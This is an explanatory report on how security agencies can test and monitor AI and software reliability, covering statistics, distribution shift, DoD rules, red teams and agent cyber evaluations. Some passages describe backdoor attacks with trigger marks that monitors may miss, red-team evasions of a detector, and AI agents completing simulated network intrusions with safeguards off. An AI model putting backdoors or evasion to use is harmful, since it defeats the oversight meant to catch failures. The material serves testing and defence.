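| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even when engineers fix faults as they appear, showing that a serious failure is rare still takes too much testing. Engineers use reliability growth models to predict a program's future failure rate from the lengthening gaps between past failures. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that making the average gap between failures 3.7 times longer took nearly 12 times as much testing. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault they needed to remove would take 340,000 years.

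These models can still be useful for modest targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends similar curves for tracking progress and predicting when a system will be good enough. It also warns that most of the models ignore changes in the environment.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

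A security agency can test its system more quickly if the system works on stored data. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. An image classifier can likewise process 30,000 pictures in an afternoon, but the agency may not have 30,000 independent, correctly labelled pictures.

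Another response is to design systems that don't need very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 under which no one could assume that a nuclear plant's safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. As with the watch-list checks, this helps only if the same fault can't defeat both the software and the separate protection.

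### What prior evidence buys

The calculations so far use only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to different failure rates based on that evidence, and updates it as test results arrive. The assessor can then calculate the probability that the failure rate is below a given limit, which is usually what a decision-maker wants to know.

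The prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that before testing starts, because the test adds almost no evidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial claim about the failure rate before testing. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor may be able to defend such a claim, for example 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not a complete set of probabilities. Infinitely many priors fit the claim. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so the true confidence is at least that high if the claim is sound.

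For a clean test, the least favourable prior is simple to work out. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than g and wants to show that it is no higher than b. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at g, the highest rate the claim allows, and everything else just above b, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n clean trials:

confidence = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

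The table shows how many failure-free trials this formula requires for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The prior claims in the table are illustrative.

| Prior confidence | Claimed rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 80% | Below 1 in 100,000 | 17,300 |
| 50% | Below 1 in 100,000 | 32,700 |
| 80% | Below 1 in 20,000 | 31,200 |
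| 80% | Below 1 in 10,000 | No number is enough |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the testing by more than two thirds, while weak evidence does not reduce it at all. In the last row, the worst-case prior places good systems exactly at the limit and bad ones just beyond it, so no test can tell them apart. The assessor needs evidence that the system is much better than the limit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make testing feasible for self-driving cars, but only if the assessor already has relatively high confidence in them.

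A single failure can undo the saving in trials. The assessor must also state the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly have, because a failure is strong evidence against any belief that failures are almost impossible. If that lowest rate is 1 in a million, one failure in the second row's 17,300 trials cuts the guaranteed confidence from 95 to about 18 per cent.

A developer's past successes can justify only limited prior confidence in a new system. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no view about it, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92 per cent. But "success" here would have to mean that each earlier system failed less than once in 100,000 trials, and showing that would have taken about 300,000 trials per system without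 a failure. The new system would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

Evidence that a program contains no faults is a strong prior for simple protection software, but it doesn't help with most AI. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* points out that nobody can expect the machine learning in a self-driving car to be fault-free.

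### Evidence after an update

Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce a program's reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. On the strictest view, testers would have to restart their count of failure-free trials after every update.

Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. More training can also make a model worse. Ish and colleagues cite research on "double descent", in which some systems improve, get worse and then improve again as training continues.

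If the agency has kept its test images, it can easily run the new version on them. This test is fair as long as the developer has not trained the model on those images or used the failures they revealed to guide the changes. Otherwise the new version may improve on the old images without improving on new ones, so the agency should keep some images that the developer never sees.

It can also run both versions on live data and have people check only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose two versions of a yes-or-no classifier disagree on 60 of 300,000 images, and the new version is wrong on 45 of those and right on 15. The update has added a net 30 errors, or 1 in 10,000 images. Checking those 60 images is enough to measure the change, but not to find errors that both versions make.

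*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to use safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards. Their method assumes that the change was an improvement. A related method is less suitable for machine learning because it combines the earlier operation with prior confidence that the software is fault-free.

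The number of trials needed after an update depends heavily on how confident the agency is in the update. In an invented example, an agency is 95 per cent confident after long service that the old version fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and 90 per cent confident that the update has not made it worse. It can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version also fails less than once in 100,000 uses. By the formula above, it needs 13,400 trials of the new version without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If it is only 60 per cent confident in the update, it needs 30,500, and the old version's record does not reduce the testing required.

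### Stopping early and testing the hard cases

In a sequential test, the agency checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are decisive. The Department of Defense recommends sequential tests for autonomous systems. The classic version, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares how well the results fit two failure rates, an acceptable one and an unacceptable one.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, and the agency will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of either mistake. Under Wald's rule, the agency rejects the system if it fails twice in roughly the first 18,500 trials. It accepts the system after about 32,700 trials without a failure, or 58,300 with one. The rule reduces testing mainly by letting the agency abandon bad systems early, since a good system still needs about as many trials without a failure as before. The agency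 must also fix the rule in advance, because if it restarted the count after each failure, even a bad system would eventually complete 30,000 trials in a row without failing.

Concentrating tests on the conditions where failures are most likely can reduce the number needed much further. Suppose 1 per cent of a system's images show fog at night, and engineers believe these images account for 90 per cent of its failures. If the overall failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the rate in those images would be 9 in 1,000. About 330 trials on them without a failure would be enough to rule that rate out, which is roughly a ninetieth of the usual number of tests.

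Using fewer trials works only if the engineers are right about where failures occur. If only 10 per cent of failures occur in fog at night, the same 330 clean trials are compatible with an overall rate of 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit. The agency can't detect this mistake from the concentrated test, which never samples the conditions where most failures occur. It could add a smaller random sample of ordinary images, but ruling out a rare failure among them would take nearly as many trials as before.

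Targeted tests are more dependable for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, opponents and other factors could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Random tests measure the average failure rate across those combinations, and that average can be low even if the system always fails in one rare condition. If that condition occurs once in 20,000 inputs, the system has a 22 per cent chance of passing 30,000 random trials. Testers who deliberately search for weak points, as an opponent would, are more likely to find it.

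Some failures will be too rare for any affordable test to detect before deployment. The Department of Defense therefore expects that future autonomous systems will need testing even after the armed forces have accepted them. One way to limit the danger during this period is "confidence bootstrapping", which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes as deployment in stages. At each stage, the assessor conservatively estimates the probability that the system will run without failure for a limited period, and safe operation during that period helps justify a longer one.

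Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the agency can extend use. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,580 uses is 95 per cent. If the agency extends use by the same proportion at each stage, doubling the record to 60,000 takes about 14 stages, and the chance of getting that far without a failure is only one in two. The agency can stop after any stage, and it can keep the system on low-stakes work until the record is longer.

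## Do test results hold in the field?

The testing calculations above assume that test inputs resemble the ones the system receives in use. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. It can come from new places, new equipment, worn sensors or an opponent who has changed tactics. Security agencies are especially exposed to it because they have few examples of the events that matter most, can't share many of those they have, and often never learn which of a system's answers were right.

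### Rare events, secret data and unknown truth

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five US missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Engineers could learn from the incident how the system raised false alarms, but they had no record of a real attack from which to measure how many launches it would miss.

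Terrorist attacks are more common but differ from one another. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that major attacks were too few and too varied to form a pattern that software could find, whereas credit card fraud gives banks many similar cases to learn from. Opponents also tamper with data about future wars. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that adversaries conceal their plans and capabilities and mislead US observers. A test set built from intelligence about an opponent's tactics may therefore contain what the opponent wanted the agency to believe.

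Secrecy keeps much of the relevant data from the people who build and test systems, so they sometimes use public substitutes. The Air Force ran DASH-3 on unclassified approximations of military data. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit released xView, a public set of satellite images with about a million labelled objects in 60 categories. The categories include buses, cranes and fishing vessels but no armoured vehicles or missile launchers, so a high score on xView is weak evidence that a system can find those.

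Another response is for evaluators to run developers' software on data that the developers never see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition this way. But the Department of Defense expects some vendors to claim that key data are proprietary and withhold them from government evaluators. Without access to the training data, an evaluator can't check whether they include the test images.

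Even when an agency has the records, it may not know what happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot missiles had succeeded in 80 per cent of engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles over Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent over Israel. It later cut the figures to 70 and 40 per cent. *Operation Desert Storm* (GAO, 1992) found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. For most of the others, the data needed to tell whether the missiles had succeeded or failed did not exist.

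An evaluator can show how much unknown outcomes matter by calculating the result twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as correct. Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, and investigators confirm 60 as correct and 10 as wrong but cannot resolve the other 30. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is between 60 and 90 per cent. Leaving out the unresolved alarms gives 86 per cent (60 of 70), which is right only if they are correct as often as the resolved ones. They probably aren't, since clear cases are easier both to resolve and to detect.

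### New equipment, weather and places

A model trained without data from below-freezing weather won't be accurate in the cold, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, points out. The study also describes slower changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor or the landscape changing in satellite images. Even an update to a sensor's software can change the data.

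An experimental Air Force system for recognising missiles performed poorly when its data came from a different sensor. According to a 2021 report by Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson said that engineers first gave the system data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the system was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson did not say how many trials there were, so the 25 per cent figure is only rough.

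Civilian researchers have published more careful measurements. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt a standard image-recognition test, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, but their ranking stayed almost the same. A test may therefore identify the better of two products while overstating how good both are.

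Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured larger shifts in *WILDS*, a collection of tests that compare familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

| Task | Conditions like those in training | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Classify land use in satellite images | 59.7% correct | 53.0% correct (later years) |
| Same task, lowest-scoring region | 58.3% correct | 32.3% correct (later years) |
| Detect tumours in tissue images | 93.2% correct | 70.3% correct (a different hospital) |

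The satellite model lost 7 points on average but 26 in the lowest-scoring region. An agency that works mainly in that region would learn little from the average.

An AI system can also perform worse at a customer's site than its developer reported. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported a 76 to 83 per cent chance that the tool would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. At the hospital they studied, the figure was 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

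These results do not give agencies a standard amount to subtract from a test score. The drops range from a few points to more than 20, depending on what changed.

### Synthetic data and simulation

Developers can fill gaps in real data with artificial examples, but someone has to show that these resemble reality. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained models on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles and tested them on real ones. They reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, but only after adjusting the training images, the models and the learning method to cope with differences between the two kinds of image. They also needed real images of all ten vehicles to measure that accuracy, so an agency that simulates a new enemy vehicle because it has no real images of one can't make the same check.

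In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense suggests comparing the main patterns of variation in the synthetic data with those in the real data. A large difference suggests a fault in how the developers generated the synthetic data. A close match is less informative, because a model may rely on a minor feature that the comparison misses. The Department acknowledges that developers and operators rarely know in advance which relationships in the data will matter.

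Results from simulations may also fail to hold in the field. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, recommended running thousands of simulated cases and then checking extreme ones in live tests. This works for conditions that testers can safely reproduce, but simulation may be the only affordable way to test a large air battle, leaving no live result for comparison.

### What US guidance requires

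The main US rules on operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which requires programmes to identify and document four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Testers can't use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Tunes the model's settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
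| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measures operational performance | Shares no items with the others, and developers never see it |

The independent test set must represent operations, include conditions absent from training, and allow for erroneous inputs. These requirements address a weakness in the usual practice, described in the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training data for testing. A random share of old data contains the same weather, places and equipment as the rest, so a system can pass the test and still fail somewhere new.

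The Department of Defense also requires programme managers to give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Survivability tests must include attempts to poison the data and evade the model. Programmes need a monitoring plan and criteria for further testing after the system enters service.

The manual sets few numerical thresholds. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment, but doesn't specify how much difference or how close a match is enough. It gives no minimum size for the independent set and doesn't say how much change should trigger a new test. It also allows that set to consist entirely of synthetic data, so a programme could meet the requirement without testing the model on any real examples.

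A separate instruction requires programmes to verify and validate data and to accredit them for a particular use. The Department of Defense had issued no official guidance on how to comply with that instruction when it published its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. Its guidebook on autonomous systems, published that September, advises programmes to record their risk tolerance and acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment.

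The manual's procedures are for models that learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) until methods for testing them mature. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, told testers that a second edition of the AI guidebook would add both subjects. They also said comprehensive testing was no longer feasible for many AI components, which leaves programmes to judge how much partial testing is enough.

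### Statistical tools and their assumptions

One way to measure or limit a model's uncertainty is to calibrate its confidence scores so that they match how often the model is right. Developers do this using examples with known answers, and the calibration holds only for similar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training set. The missile recogniser, with its 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy, is an extreme example.

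Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose an agency has 999 labelled images. It uses its model to score how poorly each image's true label fits, then ranks the scores from best fit to worst. The 900th score is the cut-off. For a new image, the system lists every label that fits at least that well, so its answer might be "tank or lorry".

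The guarantee depends on the new image being the same kind of image as the other 999. If it is, the fit of its true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so the label has at least a 90 per cent chance of making the cut-off. The method works with any model, but a poor one will produce long lists.

The argument requires the new image to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new camera or a new enemy vehicle breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. This works only if the agency knows how the mix of inputs has changed and the relationship between an input and its correct label has stayed the same.

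The guarantee is also an average. If a rare vehicle type makes up 5 per cent of the images, and the list contains the right answer for 50 per cent of those images and 92 per cent of images of common vehicles, the overall figure is still about 90 per cent.

Shift detectors compare recent inputs with the test data and raise an alarm if the two differ. They have three main weaknesses:

- They can miss changes in rare cases. In the earlier example of 100 useful reports among 100,000, the useful ones could change completely while 99.9 per cent of the flow stayed the same.
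- They can't detect a change in what an input means. If an armed group starts moving weapons in ordinary bread vans, the images of vans look as they always did, but "harmless" is no longer the right label.
- They also react to harmless changes. A daily check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing has changed.

The National Academies found that AI models cannot reliably tell when an input lies outside what they learned.

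### Opponents who adapt

A tool can do worse in the field than in tests because opponents, unlike the weather, look for its weak points. In an invented example, a tool catches 90 per cent of smuggling attempts in tests. Half the smugglers then switch to a method that it catches only 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 attempts, the tool now catches 45 of the 50 using the old method and 10 of the 50 using the new one. Detection has fallen to 55 per cent and misses have risen from 10 to 45, although the tool hasn't changed.

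Of the 55 attempts the agency knows about, 45 used the old method, so in its records that method appears to account for 82 per cent of smuggling when its real share is half. Retraining the tool on these catches would mostly improve its detection of the old method, which was already good.

A second tool might catch 70 per cent of attempts by the old method and 60 per cent by the new one. It would look much worse in a test based on past cases.

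| Share of smugglers who switch | First tool catches | Second tool catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| One third | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 55% | 65% |
| All | 20% | 60% |

If the agency expects more than a third of opponents to switch, it should prefer the second tool. The more freely opponents can choose, the more the tool's worst detection rate matters relative to its average. Testing against past attempts can't show how many will switch, because that depends partly on what opponents learn about the tool.

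Opponents can also attack the model itself. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a mark painted on a vehicle. The National Academies concluded that testers can't try every possible trigger. They recommended restricting access to training data and using monitors to detect drops in performance. Testers can check a monitor by staging a backdoor attack and seeing whether the monitor detects it. A backdoor that affects only one vehicle might still cause too few errors for a monitor to detect.

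### Terrorism risk models

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents using an event tree in which experts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. The National Research Council (2008), in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, criticised the model for treating those choices as chance events when terrorists are intelligent opponents who respond to defences. It advised the department not to use the model in that form to assess risk. In a second review, in 2010, the council found that only the department's risk methods for natural disasters were yet adequate to support decisions.

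Brown and Cox (2011) explained in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that better experts wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers can investigate their options before acting and so may know things the defender doesn't. The defender's probabilities can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for the attack that takes place.

Suppose each of five sites has a 50 per cent chance of having an unlocked gate on a given night, and the defender knows this. An attacker who picks a site without checking will get in half the time. One who first checks all five gates will find at least one unlocked 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The defender's estimate for each gate is correct, but using it as the chance that an attack will succeed understates the danger by nearly half.

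Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that no single method was likely to be enough and that event trees still had a place. The two positions are partly compatible. An agency can often test how likely a given attack is to succeed against a given defence, and use that figure in an event tree. But the probability that an attacker will choose that attack is much less stable, because it changes with the defence.

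Game theory replaces that probability with an assumption about what the attacker wants. In a security game, the defender commits to a pattern of protection, then the attacker observes it and picks the best target. Suppose one patrol can guard a harbour, where a successful attack would cause a loss of 3 units, or a depot, where the loss would be 1. If the patrol always guards the harbour, the attacker hits the depot and the loss is 1. If it splits its time equally, the attacker chooses the harbour, for an expected loss of 1.5. If it spends a randomly chosen 75 per cent of its time at the harbour, the expected loss is 0.75 at either site, the lowest the defender can achieve.

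Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this idea in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service later adopted a version for flights. An agency could apply the same principle to an AI filter by having staff check a random sample of the items the filter clears. An attacker who found a way past the filter would still run some risk of being caught.

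The results depend on the costs and motives that the analyst assigns to the attacker. If the attacker in the example valued the depot more than the harbour, perhaps for symbolic reasons, the 75 per cent schedule would leave the depot badly exposed. The usual remedy is to try several plausible sets of motives and choose a schedule that does reasonably well against all of them.

### What a red team can show

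A red team plays the opponent and tries to make a system fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

The test proved that the system had a serious weakness, which one soldier getting past would have been enough to show, but not that it would miss every soldier in battle. The number of failures in service depends on how many opponents try to get past, how many choose a method that works, and how often it works for them. A red team mainly provides evidence about how often a method works, and only for people with skill and knowledge similar to its own.

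In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners still found 2,653 firearms in carry-on bags that year. The 96 per cent failure rate in the tests applied to investigators who knew how to hide things, and a traveller who forgets there is a pistol in their bag is much easier to catch.

A red team that finds no flaws provides weaker evidence than one that finds some. The team may have had only a week and no knowledge of the model, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend a year attacking a stolen copy. The Department of Defense cautions that the assumptions behind adversarial tests may not match real threats. The team should therefore report the hours it spent, the access it had and the methods it tried. If an equally skilled team later needs 40 hours to defeat a system that once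 took two, the defence has improved, even though nobody knows how many attacks it will stop.

### Monitoring after deployment

The Department of Defense requires its test organisations to enable timely detection of data drift, which here means a gradual change in the data a system receives. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version. According to the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, detecting drift may require recording inputs and outputs that are not needed for any single mission. Before signing a contract, an agency should therefore specify what the system must log.

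| What to log | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The input, with its time, place, sensor and weather | Comparison with the test data |
| Model version, threshold and score | Linking errors to a version, and sampling by score |
| What the user saw, decided and overrode | Measurement of over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Later evidence of the truth, including "unresolved" | Upper and lower limits on precision |
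| Periods when staff stopped using the system | Detection of lost trust or hidden faults |

Random checks seldom find the cases a system misses, such as the 40 useful reports that the strict filter left among about 99,500 unflagged ones. The agency can find more of them by sampling from the unflagged reports with the highest scores. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged reports each day include 30 of the 40 useful ones, and analysts read a random 1 per cent of the 5,000, or 50 reports, each day for 100 days. They should find about 30 useful reports in total, which implies that the filter misses about 30 a day in this group. Allowing for chance, the true daily figure is probably between 20 and 43.

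The analysts learn almost nothing from this about the other 94,500 reports a day. If they also read 50 of those a day for 100 days and found nothing useful, the system could still be missing up to about 57 useful reports a day, by the rule of three. Reading both samples would take a fifth of the unit's reading time, so the agency might do it only for a few months or after a major change.

A second source of information can provide an estimate with less work. Suppose an allied agency independently identifies 20 useful reports from the same day, and the filter flagged 12 of them. That suggests a recall of 60 per cent. The estimate is too high if both agencies tend to miss the same difficult reports, as they may if they use similar tools. Investigators can also check after every known attack whether the system had received a warning and what score it gave that warning.

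Planted cases give faster results. Suppose a tool should catch 90 per cent of attempts, and the agency plants 50 realistic test cases each week. If the agency investigates whenever the tool catches fewer than 40, it will have a false alarm about once every two years. A fall in detection to 80 per cent would trigger an investigation within four weeks about 88 per cent of the time, and a fall to 55 per cent would almost certainly trigger one in the first week. But if every planted case uses the smugglers' old method, the tool will keep catching 90 per cent of them while real detection drops to 55. The agency should therefore keep adding cases that use methods discovered by red teams, investigators and allies.

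The agency should retest the system after certain changes, even if no errors have appeared. These include a new model version, a new sensor, a move to a different region, and evidence that an opponent has new equipment or has obtained the model. The agency should also add recent field data to its independent test set, or the new test will repeat the gaps in the old one.

An agency should decide in advance what result will lead it to restrict or withdraw a system. One natural limit is how well staff perform without it. The intelligence unit in the earlier example has no reason to keep its ranking tool if regular tests show that analysts now find at least as many relevant reports unaided. A serious failure may justify suspending the system sooner, before the agency knows how often such failures occur. In either case, the agency needs an earlier version it can trust or enough staff who can still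 do the work by hand.

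## What can be measured for language models and agents?

A tank detector does one task, so an agency can count its errors on a set of labelled images. A large language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, can summarise an intercepted call, translate a manual or write computer code, and its error rate differs from task to task. Often there is no single correct answer to check against, since two good analysts would summarise the same call differently. The software also usually picks each word partly at random, so the model may answer a question correctly one day and get the same question wrong the next.

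Agents, which work through a task in several steps, are even harder to measure. An agent built on a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its success rate depends on those tools, its instructions and how much computing the evaluator allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the usual limits on computing changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A success rate therefore describes only the specific combination of model, set-up and tasks tested.

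### Repeated attempts and long tasks

Suppose a model succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. In five attempts, it has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure applies if staff can easily recognise a success, such as a software repair that passes its tests. The lower figure applies if five officers each ask the model for advice and nobody checks it.

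Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20), if errors at different steps are unrelated.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 99 per cent of 20-step tasks, the agent could make an error only about once in 2,000 steps.

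The steps in a real task are seldom independent. If errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more tasks will be free of errors, and the success rate will be higher than the table shows. An agent may also correct its own mistakes. If it fixed half of them, the success rate would rise from 82 to 90 per cent. But reliability per step can fall as a task goes on and the agent loses track of what it has done. If it dropped from 99 to 97 per cent for the last ten steps, the agent would complete only 67 per cent of tasks. Evaluators should therefore run whole tasks and count the successes.

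METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses such results as a time horizon. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length it completes four times in five, is much shorter. In December 2025 METR estimated the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes; newer models can do longer tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), or 93 minutes. It was only 27 minutes, so the model must also have failed at many fairly short tasks. An agency that needs a task done reliably should ask for the 80 per cent horizon, though even that allows one failure in five. METR's tasks are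 also mostly software work, so neither horizon is strong evidence of how well a model does intelligence analysis.

### Benchmarks built for security work

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* points out that commercial benchmarks often measure work with a market price. SWE-bench, for example, uses real software problems, and each one a model solves saves a known amount of labour. Strategic and operational results have no market price. Cyber security is easier to score than most security work because an agent either gains control of a computer or doesn't.

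AISI tests models on 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Even if all 95 tasks were at expert level, the gap would be fewer than three tasks, too few to rank the two models. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a whole attack. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, that would imply about 95 per cent reliability per step. With only ten attempts, however, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

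Newer models have done much better on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route through them. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

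The models succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the success rate on this network above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. It was small, with no real users and no staff watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

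A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all solve everything in it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests, which have not reached that point. GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither of the two models tested solved any in the top tier.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Cyber defence offers some of the clearest evidence of usefulness, because researchers can plant flaws in software and count how many a system finds and repairs. DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that worked without human help on 54 million lines of code. Together the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*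 (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 per cent found and 25 per cent repaired.

These totals pool the results of seven systems, so an agency that installed one of them should expect fewer. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This is more direct evidence of usefulness, but no one knows how many others they missed.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That understates the cost per flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of each successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final round, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. Seven teams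 were duplicating one another's work, so a single system might cost less per flaw, but neither the $152 nor the $5,000 includes two years of development.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had used their systems to find and report 83 flaws in more than 30 projects outside the competition, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid them $830,000 in prizes. The teams first had to adapt their tools to produce reports that software maintainers could read, because the competition's scoring software had needed only data.

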